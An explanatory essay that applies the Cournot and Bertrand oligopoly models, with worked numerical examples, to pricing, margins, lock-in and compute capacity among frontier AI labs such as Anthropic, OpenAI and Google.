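# Cournot and Bertrand Oligopoly Models Applied to Frontier AI Competition

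## What do the Cournot and Bertrand models say?

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others' profits. Economists' two basic models of it are named after nineteenth-century French mathematicians. In the Cournot model, firms choose at the same time how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. In the Bertrand model, firms choose prices at the same time, and customers buy from the cheapest. *Cournot Competition*, Andrew Daughety's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, calls the Cournot model the "primary workhorse" for studying imperfect competition.

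The choice between Cournot and Bertrand matters for artificial intelligence because only a handful of companies, the frontier labs, train models at or near the highest current capability. If two or three of them sell equally good models at equal cost, they earn healthy margins under Cournot's assumptions but none under Bertrand's. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relied on Cournot in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, arguing that an industry of three firms that behave rationally and independently settles at margins above zero. Rationality and a small number of firms are not enough for that conclusion, since two rational firms in the Bertrand model compete until their margins are zero. Amodei also said that the labs' models differ from one another, which is a separate and probably better argument for margins above zero.

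Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. For a frontier lab, this is mainly the computing cost of inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. The cost of training the model does not grow with the number of users, so it is a fixed cost and not part of marginal cost. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

All the arithmetic uses an invented market. When sellers offer Q units in total, buyers pay a price P = 12 − Q, and each unit costs 3 to supply. A monopolist's profit is (9 − Q)Q, which is highest at Q = 4.5. The monopoly price is therefore 7.5 and the profit 20.25.

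### Firms that choose quantities

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), Cournot imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who supply the same market. Each owner takes the other's output as given and chooses the output that maximizes his own profit.

In general form, let demand be P = a − bQ and let n equal firms each have a constant marginal cost c. If a firm's rivals together produce R units, its profit from producing q units is

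q(a − b(q + R) − c).

An extra unit brings in the market price, but it also pushes that price down on every unit the firm already sells. The firm stops where these two effects, together with the cost of the unit, balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives a − c − bR − 2bq = 0, and hence the firm's best response:

q = (a − c − bR) / (2b).

Equal firms produce equal amounts in equilibrium, so R = (n − 1)q. Substituting this in gives

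- quantity per firm: (a − c) / (b(n + 1))
- price: (a + nc) / (n + 1)
- profit per firm: (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²).

With two firms in the example, each produces 3 units, the price is 6 and each earns 9. Cournot also showed how the firms might reach these outputs. If firm 1 starts at the monopoly output of 4.5, firm 2's best reply is 2.25. Firm 1 then cuts its output to 3.375, firm 2 raises its output to about 2.81, and the adjustments get smaller as both outputs approach 3.

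The two firms could earn more by coordinating. If each produced 2.25, they would split the monopoly profit and earn 10.125 each. But if one firm produces 2.25, the other's best output is 3.375, which earns it 11.39 and leaves its rival with 7.59. Both firms have this incentive to produce more, and Cournot concluded that the joint optimum lasts only "by means of a formal engagement".

| Market | Price | Units sold | Profit per firm | Margin, (P − c)/P |
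|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 7.50 | 4.50 | 20.25 | 60% |
| Cournot, two firms | 6.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 | 50% |
| Cournot, three firms | 5.25 | 6.75 | 5.06 | 43% |
| Cournot, ten firms | 3.82 | 8.18 | 0.67 | 21% |
| Bertrand, two or more firms | 3.00 | 9.00 | 0 | 0% |

The last column matches what accountants call gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers and before research and training. A simple rule governs it in the Cournot model, and the rule does not need straight-line demand or equal costs. For each firm,

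(P − c) / P = market share / elasticity of demand,

where elasticity is the percentage fall in sales that follows a one per cent rise in price. The rule is a rearrangement of the condition that Cournot wrote down for firms with costs of their own. In the two-firm example each share is one half and the elasticity at a price of 6 is exactly 1, so the margin is 50%. The textbook chapter *17.1 Cournot Oligopoly* has a helpful way of reading the result for equal firms: they price as a monopolist would if demand were n times as elastic.

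The rule also implies that firms with lower marginal costs have larger market shares, because all firms sell at the same price and a lower cost leaves a larger margin. In Cournot's example of two coal mines, if mine A sells 20,000 hectolitres and mine B sells 15,000, extracting another thousand must cost more at mine B. A high share in this model is therefore as much a sign of low cost as of market power.

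### Firms that choose prices

In the Bertrand model, the same two firms set prices. If both charge 7.5, they split the 4.5 units sold and earn 10.125 each. A firm that cuts its price to 7.49 takes every customer and earns almost the full 20.25, but its rival can then cut to 7.48. At any shared price above cost, a small enough cut wins the whole market and nearly doubles the firm's profit. This holds even at 3.01 if firms can cut by fractions of a cent.

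Undercutting stops when both firms charge 3, which equals their unit cost. No other pair of prices is an equilibrium. If both firms charge the same price above 3, either can gain by charging slightly less. If both charge more than 3 but their prices differ, the more expensive firm sells nothing and would gain by undercutting the other. If one charges exactly 3 and the other charges more, the cheaper firm could raise its price a little and still keep every customer. A firm that sells below 3 loses money on each unit. When both charge 3, a firm that cut its price would lose money, and one that raised it would sell nothing. The result is nearly the same with more than two firms. According to lecture notes from UC Davis, no firm prices below cost and at least two price exactly at cost.

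When two identical firms compete on price, they push it down to marginal cost, a result economists call the Bertrand paradox. In the example, a second seller lowers the price from 7.5 to 3, and additional sellers have no further effect. In the Cournot model, the price falls gradually as firms are added, approaching 3 as their number grows without limit.

The argument leans on a good many assumptions.

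- The products are identical, so a buyer has no reason to pay a cent more for one of them.
- The firms have equal marginal costs, and those costs stay constant as output grows.
- Either firm can serve the whole market.
- The firms set prices once.
- Every buyer knows every price and can switch freely.

The Bertrand result depends heavily on the firms having equal costs. Suppose one firm's cost falls to 2 while its rival's stays at 3. The cheaper firm can charge just under 3, sell about 9 units and earn a profit of roughly 9, while the rival sells nothing. The result also depends on marginal cost staying constant as output changes. Delbono and Lambertini (2015), in *Bertrand versus Cournot with Convex Variable Costs*, studied firms whose marginal cost rises with output and found a continuum of price equilibria instead of a single one. In some of these equilibria, price competition can be less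 intense than quantity competition, which reverses the usual ranking.

Neither model's pricing formula includes fixed costs. A firm that sells at marginal cost has nothing left to pay for training, so two identical labs in the Bertrand model would each lose everything they had spent on it. A second lab that foresaw this would stay out, and the first would keep charging 7.5. Bertrand competition, the harsher of the two, can therefore end in monopoly when there is a cost of entry. Cournot competition allows more firms to enter. In the example, a second firm can cover any fixed cost up to 9, and a third can enter if the fixed cost is below about 5.06.

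### How Bertrand got a model

The usual account of the two models is mostly wrong about Bertrand and a little unfair to Cournot. In that account, Cournot had firms choose quantities in 1838, and Joseph Bertrand answered in 1883 with a model in which they choose prices.

Bertrand wrote a short and rather dismissive review of two books, one by Cournot and one by Léon Walras. He objected that the spring owners would undercut each other without end, since an owner who alone lowers his price attracts all the buyers. He said there was "no solution", not that the price would settle at cost. Magnan de Bornier (1992) published an English translation of the review in *The "Cournot-Bertrand Debate"* and argued that Bertrand had misread Cournot's book, because two prices for the same water cannot exist in Cournot's market. Magnan de Bornier interpreted Bertrand as thinking that the owners would collude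 and that no other outcome could last.

In some of Cournot's models sellers choose quantities, and in others they choose prices. His monopolist searches for the best price, and he switched to quantities for the two springs because the algebra was more convenient. In a later chapter, one monopolist sells copper and another sells zinc to makers of brass, and each chooses a price. Dimand and Dore (1999), in *Cournot, Bertrand, and game theory*, therefore credit Cournot with both types of model and Bertrand with neither.

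Other economists developed the price model. In 1897, Francis Edgeworth let two owners of springs with limited supply set separate prices and concluded that prices would never settle. A year later, the American economist Irving Fisher stated the modern version in *Cournot and Mathematical Economics*. He argued that if each seller expects the rival's price to stay fixed, each undersells the other while any profit remains, and the result is the same as under unlimited competition. Fisher cited Bertrand, among others, in a footnote. Edward Chamberlin and Harold Hotelling also credited Bertrand in 1929, and by 1940 George Stigler was presenting the Cournot and Bertrand models as the pair that textbooks still use. *The Bertrand Paradox, the Useless Auctioneer and the Launhardt Model* (Lambertini and Mosca, 2014) proposes that the German engineer Wilhelm Launhardt had earlier modelled price competition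 between two sellers with constant costs.

Dos Santos Ferreira (2025), in *Have We Done with the Cournot-Bertrand Debate?*, reads the original texts as a dispute over how fiercely rivals compete rather than over whether they set prices or quantities. Kreps and Scheinkman, in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983), add that the models differ in timing. Cournot's firms produce first and then take whatever price clears the market, while Bertrand's firms set a price first and then produce what customers order. Kreps and Scheinkman call it "witless to argue in the abstract" about whether Cournot or Bertrand was right, because the answer depends on the industry.

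### How a rival responds

Fisher objected to both models, writing that no businessman assumes a rival's output or price will stay fixed, any more than a chess player assumes the opponent won't move. Modern theory partly answers this objection by assuming that firms act simultaneously, so none can react to the others, and that in equilibrium each firm's expectations about the others are correct. It also considers whether a firm would want to raise or lower its own output or price if it expected something different from its rival.

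When firms choose quantities, a firm usually produces less if it expects its rival to produce more. In the two-firm example, the best response is q = 4.5 − R/2, where R is the rival's output, so a firm that expects one more unit from its rival cuts its own output by half a unit. The rival's extra output lowers the price, which makes expansion less worthwhile. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), called choices that offset each other strategic substitutes. Kreps and Scheinkman prove the pattern for any demand curve that is straight or bends outwards, provided marginal cost does not fall as output grows. The pattern can fail when the demand curve bends strongly inwards.

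Firms' prices tend to move together, in which case they are called strategic complements. If a rival charges 6, a firm wants to charge just under 6, and if the rival raises its price to 7, the firm wants to raise its own. The link is weaker when products differ, but prices normally still move in the same direction, because a rival that raises its price loses some customers to the firm, which can then charge more.

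The distinction determines whether a firm gains by committing to an aggressive move. Suppose firm 1 publicly commits to producing 4.5 units before firm 2 chooses its quantity. Firm 2 then cuts its output to 2.25, and the price is 5.25. Firm 1 earns 10.125 instead of 9, and firm 2 earns about 5.06. Publicly committing to a low price brings no such gain, because the rival's best response is to set a low price too.

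### Escaping the paradox by playing again

The three standard resolutions of the Bertrand paradox are differentiation, limited capacity and repeated play. Differentiation gives each seller some customers who will not switch sellers over a tiny price difference, and limited capacity prevents a price-cutter from serving everyone. Repeated play requires only that the firms expect to compete again, with no change in products or costs.

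Let the two firms in the example set prices in every period, with no known last period. Each charges the monopoly price of 7.5 as long as both have always done so. If either ever cuts, both charge 3 from then on. The threat is credible because 3 is already the equilibrium of a single round. Write δ, the discount factor, for the value today of one unit of profit next period. A firm that holds its price earns 10.125 every period, worth 10.125/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that cuts earns just under 20.25 once and nothing afterwards. Holding the price is worthwhile if

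10.125 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20.25, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Economists call this tacit collusion because the price stays high without any agreement. Fisher noticed the behaviour in 1898, when he wrote that a seller may take great care to preserve the "modus vivendi" and avoid a rate war.

Firms that reprice monthly easily meet the requirement of a discount factor of at least one half, because ordinary interest rates put δ close to 1. Detecting secret discounts is the harder requirement. If a discount goes unnoticed for k periods, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2, and k can be large when big customers negotiate in private. The minimum δ also rises with the number of sellers, to 2/3 for three firms and 1 − 1/n for n firms. Finally, δ includes the chance that the rivalry continues, so a lab that expects the next generation of models to remake the market has less future profit to protect.

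Even when the condition holds, it barely narrows down the price. Two patient sellers of identical products may charge anything from cost (3) to the monopoly price (7.5). Every price in that range meets the same condition, because a cut always roughly doubles one period's profit and eliminates all later profit.

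## Is access to AI models sold at cost?

Software developers usually access AI models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to a model and receive its reply. Sellers charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, and usually charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. In the Bertrand model, these prices would equal the computing cost of inference. The evidence indicates that prices for the leading closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, are well above that cost. Open-weight models, whose published parameters any company can run, are much cheaper, and their prices are closer to the Bertrand prediction.

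### The case for commodity pricing

Commoditization means products become so similar that customers choose by price alone. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur argue that frontier inference meets the conditions for it unusually well. At least three companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) keep producing models that perform similarly, and hundreds of public benchmarks let customers verify this. No lab has a regional monopoly, as many railroads did, and each could serve the whole market once the present shortage of computing capacity ends. Developers can switch suppliers with little work because routing services connect them to many models through one interface. Narayanan and Kapur also think collusion is unlikely because the makers of slightly weaker models compete fiercely.

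They also argue that the labs have similar costs, but this argument is weaker. Part of their evidence is that the labs spend similar amounts on training, but only inference costs affect the Bertrand price, and those may differ. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment researcher's profile of the company, Google runs its models on its own chips, which can make inference cheaper.

Open-weight models are this market's closest equivalent to Cournot's mineral water, because many companies can sell the same model. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 companies selling inference on the marketplace OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 by December 2025. Each of 14 open-weight models was available from at least ten of these companies. With so many sellers, the Cournot and Bertrand models predict similar prices. In the example market, twenty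 firms would charge 3.43 under Cournot and 3 under Bertrand.

Open-weight models also put pressure on closed ones. Sacra gives the example of the coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2.5 model on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot and so relies less on Anthropic's Claude.

### Quality leads and varied tastes

Suppose two labs' models each cost 3 per unit to serve, but buyers value one at 2 more per unit than the other. The weaker lab cannot charge less than 3 without losing money, so the stronger lab charges just under 5. Every buyer chooses the stronger model, which is worth 2 more to them for slightly less than 2 extra. If the example's demand curve describes what buyers would pay for the weaker model, the stronger lab sells about 9 units and makes a profit of about 18. The weaker lab sells nothing but still limits the price, since the stronger lab would charge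 8.50 if it had no rival.

This margin lasts only as long as the lead. If the follower catches up, both labs are back at 3.

Buyers may also disagree about which model is better. Economists often represent this with the logit model, in which a buyer's benefit from product i is vᵢ − αpᵢ plus a random personal taste. Here vᵢ is the product's average appeal, pᵢ is its price and α is buyers' sensitivity to price. Under the standard assumption about how tastes vary, the product's share of buyers is

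sᵢ = exp(vᵢ − αpᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ − αpⱼ).

A small price rise earns a firm more from the share s of buyers who stay. It also drives buyers away at the rate αs(1 − s), and each of them would have brought in p − c. The firm stops raising its price when the gain equals the loss, so that s = (p − c)αs(1 − s), which gives

p − c = 1 / (α(1 − s)).

If n equal firms share all the buyers, then s = 1/n and the markup is n/(α(n − 1)). With a unit cost of 3 and α = 1, two firms each charge 5, three charge 4.50 and ten charge 4.11. However many firms enter, the price stays above 4 instead of approaching 3 as in the Cournot model, because each new firm's product suits some buyers better than any other. This floor falls as α rises, meaning that buyers give more weight to price relative to their own preferences, and it approaches the Bertrand result of price equal to unit cost as α grows without limit.

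The effect of new competitors on AI prices therefore depends on what they sell. A lab whose model has distinct strengths leaves most of the existing margins in place, whereas a new host of an open-weight model that others already offer adds no variety.

### What developers bought in 2025

Demirer and colleagues collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, which mainly serves app developers and handled over 100 trillion tokens in 2025. They added firm-level usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud through June 2025. To compare models, they used an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis builds from eight benchmarks. Neither marketplace represents the whole industry, because programming made up nearly half of recent OpenRouter usage and Azure's customers mostly used OpenAI's models.

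The first of the paper's six facts is that supply grew during 2025. The number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Most of the new developers published their parameters, while the number of developers with closed models stayed at ten from April onwards.

The second fact is that models with nearly the same index score differed in price by as much as a hundredfold. Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models of equal measured intelligence (87% in the regression), yet most customers did not switch to them. The open-weight share of tokens rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August and was back at 25% by December. These figures conflict with the paper's introduction, where the share is below 30% throughout.

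Leadership also changed quickly. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of usage at some point in the year, and none of December's ten most used models existed in February.

Fourth, the labs' models are differentiated. The models that people used for programming had an average index score of 0.51, against 0.32 for translation, so many buyers saw no reason to pay for the best model available. Customers also seem loyal to a particular lab's models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of rival labs' models barely changed. If customers had regarded the labs' models as interchangeable, the new model should have taken customers from rivals too.

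Azure's records also support this. Slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others still relied on one model for over 90% of their usage. Demirer and colleagues infer that firms were mainly experimenting with their second model.

Comparing hosts of the same open-weight model on the same day gives an estimate of how demand responds to price. Hosts that charged 1% more handled about 1.1% fewer tokens, whereas in the Bertrand model they would have lost all their customers.

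However, a profit-maximizing host that faced an elasticity of 1.11 would charge about ten times its cost, which is implausible when many other companies sell the same model. The estimate probably reflects only how buyers respond within days of a price change. It may also be affected by OpenRouter's software, which chooses the host for some customers, and by popular hosts slowing down under heavy use. Demirer and colleagues describe the elasticities as preliminary and short-run.

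The basic Cournot and Bertrand models both predict a single price for identical products, but hosts charge quite different prices for the same open-weight AI model, partly because some hosts are faster. Even so, these prices move as if hosts were competing on price. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open-weight models, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

For closed models, the 90% gap suggests price competition between products that differ. It does not establish a 90% margin, since closed models may cost more to run. The index may also leave out things that customers pay for, such as reliability, privacy or support.

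### Falling prices and steady prices

The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen sharply, while the price of the newest models has held fairly steady. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid during 2025 stayed near $1 per million tokens read and between $2 and $4 per million written, as customers moved to better models. Closed models mostly kept their launch prices, and their successors often launched at similar ones.

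This fits the quality-lead account, in which a lab charges for an advantage until rivals match it. But most of a thousandfold fall in price must have come from cheaper inference rather than shrinking margins. If costs had stayed the same, the original margin would have had to be at least 99.9% of the price. Lower costs reduce prices in both the Cournot and Bertrand models. If unit cost in the example drops from 3 to 1, the Bertrand price also drops from 3 to 1, and the price with two Cournot firms drops from 6 to 4.67.

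According to Sacra, Anthropic's list price for Sonnet 5.5 in late 2026 was $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Opus 5.5 cost $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50. When labs cut prices, they usually do so as they release a new version. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus attributes a decrease of about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026 to such cuts and to contract discounts. That is between 3% and 4% of the quarter's revenue, far less than would be lost in a price war that pushed prices down to marginal cost.

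Some of the cheapest access may already be sold below cost, which the textbook Cournot and Bertrand models don't allow. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) puts the lowest token prices below the cost of serving the tokens.

Customers care about the cost of a finished task, and the price per token can be a poor guide to that. An AI agent fixing a software bug may call the model many times as it reads files, edits them and runs tests. Suppose one model costs $10 per million written tokens and uses 600,000 for a job, while another costs $50 per million and uses 100,000. The job costs $6 with the first and $5 with the second. The 90% discount on open-weight models is per token, so the saving on a completed job could be larger or smaller.

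### Gross margins

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later. The clearest evidence on pricing comes from the second quarter, when Nolan reports that revenue was $11.6 billion and total operating expenses were $10.6 billion. Those expenses covered research and training as well as inference, so Anthropic must on average have charged customers more than it cost to serve them, regardless of how much computing went into training.

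Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and Sacra puts spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.86 billion. Subtracting that spending leaves 42% of revenue, down from 52% a quarter earlier. Some of the spending went to training and other uses besides serving customers, so the share left after paying for inference computing alone was higher. Sacra warns that these figures do not establish a gross margin.

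Anthropic's margin on one more sale in the third quarter was probably lower than its average margin, because marginal cost depends on the price of the next unit of computing, and that price was high. The company rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, which cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts, according to the prospectus text in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

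Outside analysts give higher figures. The economist Brad DeLong relays an estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. The investor Tomasz Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who puts Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt of computing and the cost at $10 million to $15 million, which implies a margin of 70% to 80%. Both estimates appear to draw on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement adds little evidence. Tunguz also gives a gross margin of −94% for 2024, which would mean that Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue.

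Accounting choices make labs' gross margins hard to compare. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue and lists the cloud company's cut under sales and marketing, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. If the customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving the model costs $30, the reported gross margin is 70%. A lab that booked only its own $80 would report 62.5% on the same sale. The cloud company's cut rises with every sale, so economically it is part of marginal cost, and the relevant margin for both oligopoly models is 50%.

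OpenAI's public figures are less useful. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites audited accounts for 2025 that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of $34 billion. That total includes much more than the cost of serving customers, so the loss does not mean that OpenAI sold access below marginal cost.

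Anthropic's positive margin is strong evidence against pure Bertrand competition but weak evidence for Cournot, because other models also produce positive margins. In the worked examples, three Cournot firms have a margin of 43%, while a lab with a quality lead of 2 has a margin of about 40%, as do two logit firms with α = 1. Tacit collusion can support any margin up to 60%. Scarce computing capacity can also hold prices up.

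A proper test would use the Cournot rule that a firm's margin equals its market share divided by the elasticity of demand for the whole market. A lab with a third of the market would have a 42% margin if that elasticity were 0.8 and a 67% margin if it were 0.5. Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity for individual hosts and say only that the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller, so it could be either 0.8 or 0.5.

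### Moving into applications

Few of Anthropic's customers have made long-term commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that they can leave at any time. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract at the end of September 2026, less than it earned in that quarter. Even so, Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

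Narayanan and Kapur doubt that margins on plain model access can last. They expect prices to approach marginal cost once training stops producing large improvements. They point to earlier industries that built expensive infrastructure and kept little of its value. Airlines, for instance, typically have net margins of 2% to 4%, whereas business software companies have sustained gross margins of 75% or more for decades. They calculate that recovering $4 trillion to $8 trillion of AI investment over five years at a 5% net margin would take annual revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion.

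Some argue that the labs can best avoid selling at cost by selling products built on their models. ChatGPT already brings in most of OpenAI's revenue, and Anthropic has its coding agent, Claude Code. Such products accumulate a customer's documents, conversation history and working routines, which are hard to move. Employees learn one vendor's tools and may forget how to work without them. Long contracts and bundling with other software also make switching harder.

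In the example market, suppose a customer would lose 1.5 per unit by switching to a rival that charges 3. The current supplier can then charge just under 4.5. A quality lead worth 1.5 per unit would support the same price, but the customer would then get a better product for the extra money.

However, lock-in does not guarantee profits, because labs can compete for customers before those customers are locked in. If a captive customer will bring in an extra 1.5 per unit next year, a lab can afford to lose 1.5 per unit this year to win that customer. Identical labs would bid this year's price down to 1.5 and earn nothing over the two years. This could explain some of the below-cost prices. For example, when xAI launched its Grok Code Fast 1 model in August 2025, it subsidized the price, and the model was free in one popular coding app. Demirer and colleagues found that the model gained a large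 share of OpenRouter usage within a week.

Selling applications also puts labs in competition with their own customers. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a legal product. Spellbook could do this because companies that buy only model access can still switch providers easily.

Narayanan and Kapur worry most about what happens if the strategy succeeds. They imagine an AI "digital worker" that knows how every team in a company operates and that the company "effectively" cannot dismiss. They want regulators to consider portability and interoperability rules before companies become this dependent, and to examine applications as well as the chips, data centres and models they run on.

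Their forecast for plain model access is less certain. Slower progress would shrink quality leads but not necessarily make buyers' tastes more alike. If programmers still preferred one lab's model and lawyers another's, the logit markup would remain even without lock-in.

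## How do the models explain spending on compute and capability?

Frontier labs commit billions of dollars to computing power before they know what they will earn from it. Amodei mentioned Cournot while arguing that this spending can be profitable. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he imagined spending $100 billion a year on compute. Half of it would serve customers and bring in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half would train new models, leaving $50 billion in profit.

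Amodei used a second invented example to explain why labs were losing money at the time. A lab spends $1 billion training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. That same year, however, the lab spends $10 billion training the successor, so the company loses $7 billion. Amodei expects such losses to end when training budgets level off, which he thinks must happen because compute is growing threefold a year and the economy cannot grow that fast.

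Patel replied that a lab has to train the next model. Otherwise it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins, because customers pay extra only for a model that beats the alternatives. He concluded that Amodei's profits depend on progress never stopping. Amodei disagreed. He expects three or perhaps four labs to settle at moderate margins, as the large cloud-computing companies have.

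Patel had in mind profits that come from a lead in quality. Amodei's profits would have to persist even between equally good labs, so something must keep those labs from undercutting each other. He pointed to differences between the labs' models, but that is not the mechanism in Cournot's model. If companies set their own prices, the compute they bought in advance is the best candidate for producing a Cournot result.

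### Capacity first, prices later

Kreps and Scheinkman proved that price-setting firms can arrive at Cournot's prices and quantities if they have to build capacity first. In their model, two identical firms choose capacities at the same time, see what the other has built, and then set prices. Neither can sell more than its capacity.

In this example, the market is the usual one, P = 12 − Q, capacity costs 3 a unit, and production is free once capacity is built. If each firm builds 3 units, both charge 6. A price cut would not increase a firm's sales, because it already sells everything it can produce. If it raised its price to 7, it would sell only 2 units and its revenue would fall from 18 to 14. Each firm therefore earns a profit of 18 − 9 = 9, as in the Cournot model.

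If each firm builds 6 units of capacity, the two together can supply every buyer even at a price of zero. Zero is not an equilibrium price, though, because a firm that charged 3 would still sell 3 units to buyers its rival could not supply, for revenue of 9. If both charge 3, either can undercut the other and sell 6 units instead of 4.5. Undercutting raises revenue until the price reaches 1.5, where selling all 6 units also brings in 9 and a firm does just as well by charging 3. No pair of fixed prices is stable, so in equilibrium each firm picks its price at random between 1.5 and 3 and expects revenue of 9. Each firm's capacity cost 18, so each expects to lose 9.

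Firms that foresee this build 3 units each, which Kreps and Scheinkman show is the only equilibrium outcome. Their proof requires identical products and a demand curve that is straight or bends outwards. Each unit of capacity must cost something, and at least as much as the one before, but this cost can be small compared with the cost of production.

The proof also depends on a rationing rule, which determines who gets the cheaper firm's output when it runs out. Kreps and Scheinkman assume it goes to the buyers who value it most, which leaves the more expensive firm with those who value it least. *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) argues that the Cournot outcome is unlikely when firms choose capacity first and price later. It finds that competition tends to be stronger than Cournot predicts and that firms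 tend to end up with unequal sizes.

A small change to the example shows why the rule matters. Let capacity cost 1.5, so that Cournot firms build 3.5 units each and charge 5. Suppose the cheaper firm serves buyers in random order. If one firm raises its price to 6, half of the buyers willing to pay 6 are still unserved, and it sells them 3 units for 18. That beats the 17.5 it earned before, so a price of 5 no longer holds. Under Kreps and Scheinkman's rule it would have sold only 2.5 units, for 15. (With the original capacities of 3 each, the price of 6 survives random rationing.)

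Moreno and Ubeda (2006), in *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome*, avoid the problem by having firms name only a minimum price. All sales then take place at the market-clearing price, as in Spain's wholesale electricity market. AI labs sell at their own posted prices, so this approach doesn't fit them well. Kreps and Scheinkman's rationing rule, which gives priority to the customers who would pay most, doesn't fit well either. When compute is short, labs limit usage, and a usage limit doesn't select those customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic reducing quotas at peak hours. Limited capacity probably does soften price competition between labs, but there is little reason to expect exactly the Cournot margin.

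### When demand is a guess

Amodei explains profit and loss differently from the overbuilding example. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so a lab has to order compute long before it knows how much customers will want. He said that labs make profits when they underestimate demand and losses when they overestimate it. A lab that bought $1 trillion of compute a year and earned only $800 billion would go bankrupt.

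In the example where each firm built 6 units, both knew the demand curve and built too much. To represent Amodei's case, suppose demand will be either P = 9 − Q or P = 15 − Q, with equal probability, and the firms must build before they know which. It is still an equilibrium for each firm to build 3 units. If demand is weak, the price is 3 and both firms break even. If it is strong, the price is 9 and each earns 18. Each firm's average profit is 9, as before, but its profit in any one year depends mostly on luck.

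Larger demand surprises also change the capacities firms choose. *Bertrand-Edgeworth competition, demand uncertainty, and asymmetric outcomes* (Reynolds and Wilson, 2000) showed that if demand varies enough, there is no equilibrium in which identical firms choose the same capacity. In the example, this happens once demand swings by more than 3 in either direction. *Endogenous Capacities and Price Competition* (De Frutos and Fabra) found that uncertain demand also lowers prices on average. Amodei suspects that some rivals with bigger compute budgets haven't "written down the spreadsheet". He may be right, but equally careful labs could also end up with very different budgets.

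In his account, unlike in the textbook capacity model, compute that customers don't use can go to research, so a lab that overestimates demand loses money but trains stronger models.

### Is compute a fixed capacity?

A lab that runs short of compute can rent more or divert some from training. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) models firms that can exceed their capacity at an extra cost per unit. The Cournot outcome still holds if that cost is at least as high as the Cournot price. If the cost is lower, it becomes the market price.

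In the example, the Cournot price is 6 and capacity bought in advance costs 3 per unit. If either firm can rent more at short notice for 4 per unit, neither can keep the price above 4, because the other would rent capacity and undercut it. The firms build 8 units in total, and if they split the market equally, each earns 4 instead of 9. As the rental cost approaches 3, profit approaches zero. Amodei's Cournot margin therefore depends on the cost of renting compute at short notice.

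Compute was expensive in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic rented a lot of it. Rijo reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after making about $1 billion the quarter before. Revenue rose 46% between the two quarters, which by Amodei's rule should have left less compute for research and raised profit. But the rule assumes a fixed stock of compute, and Anthropic rented more. These figures don't show how much of the added compute served customers and how much went into training.

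A lab that moves compute from training to serving gives up some research. Amodei thinks the last part of a research budget adds fairly little, because capability rises with the logarithm of spending. If a lab with $100 billion of compute raised the training share from 50% to 70%, it would have only 1.4 times as much training compute, and he suggested that the extra $20 billion might do more good serving customers or hiring engineers. The option to move compute makes each lab's serving capacity flexible, which weakens the Cournot result. It doesn't add to the industry's total supply of chips, which is limited until new data centres open.

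Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that these chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, on requests of 8,000 tokens. For requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of long coding sessions, the estimate falls to 500 million. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so a shortage is most likely for long requests.

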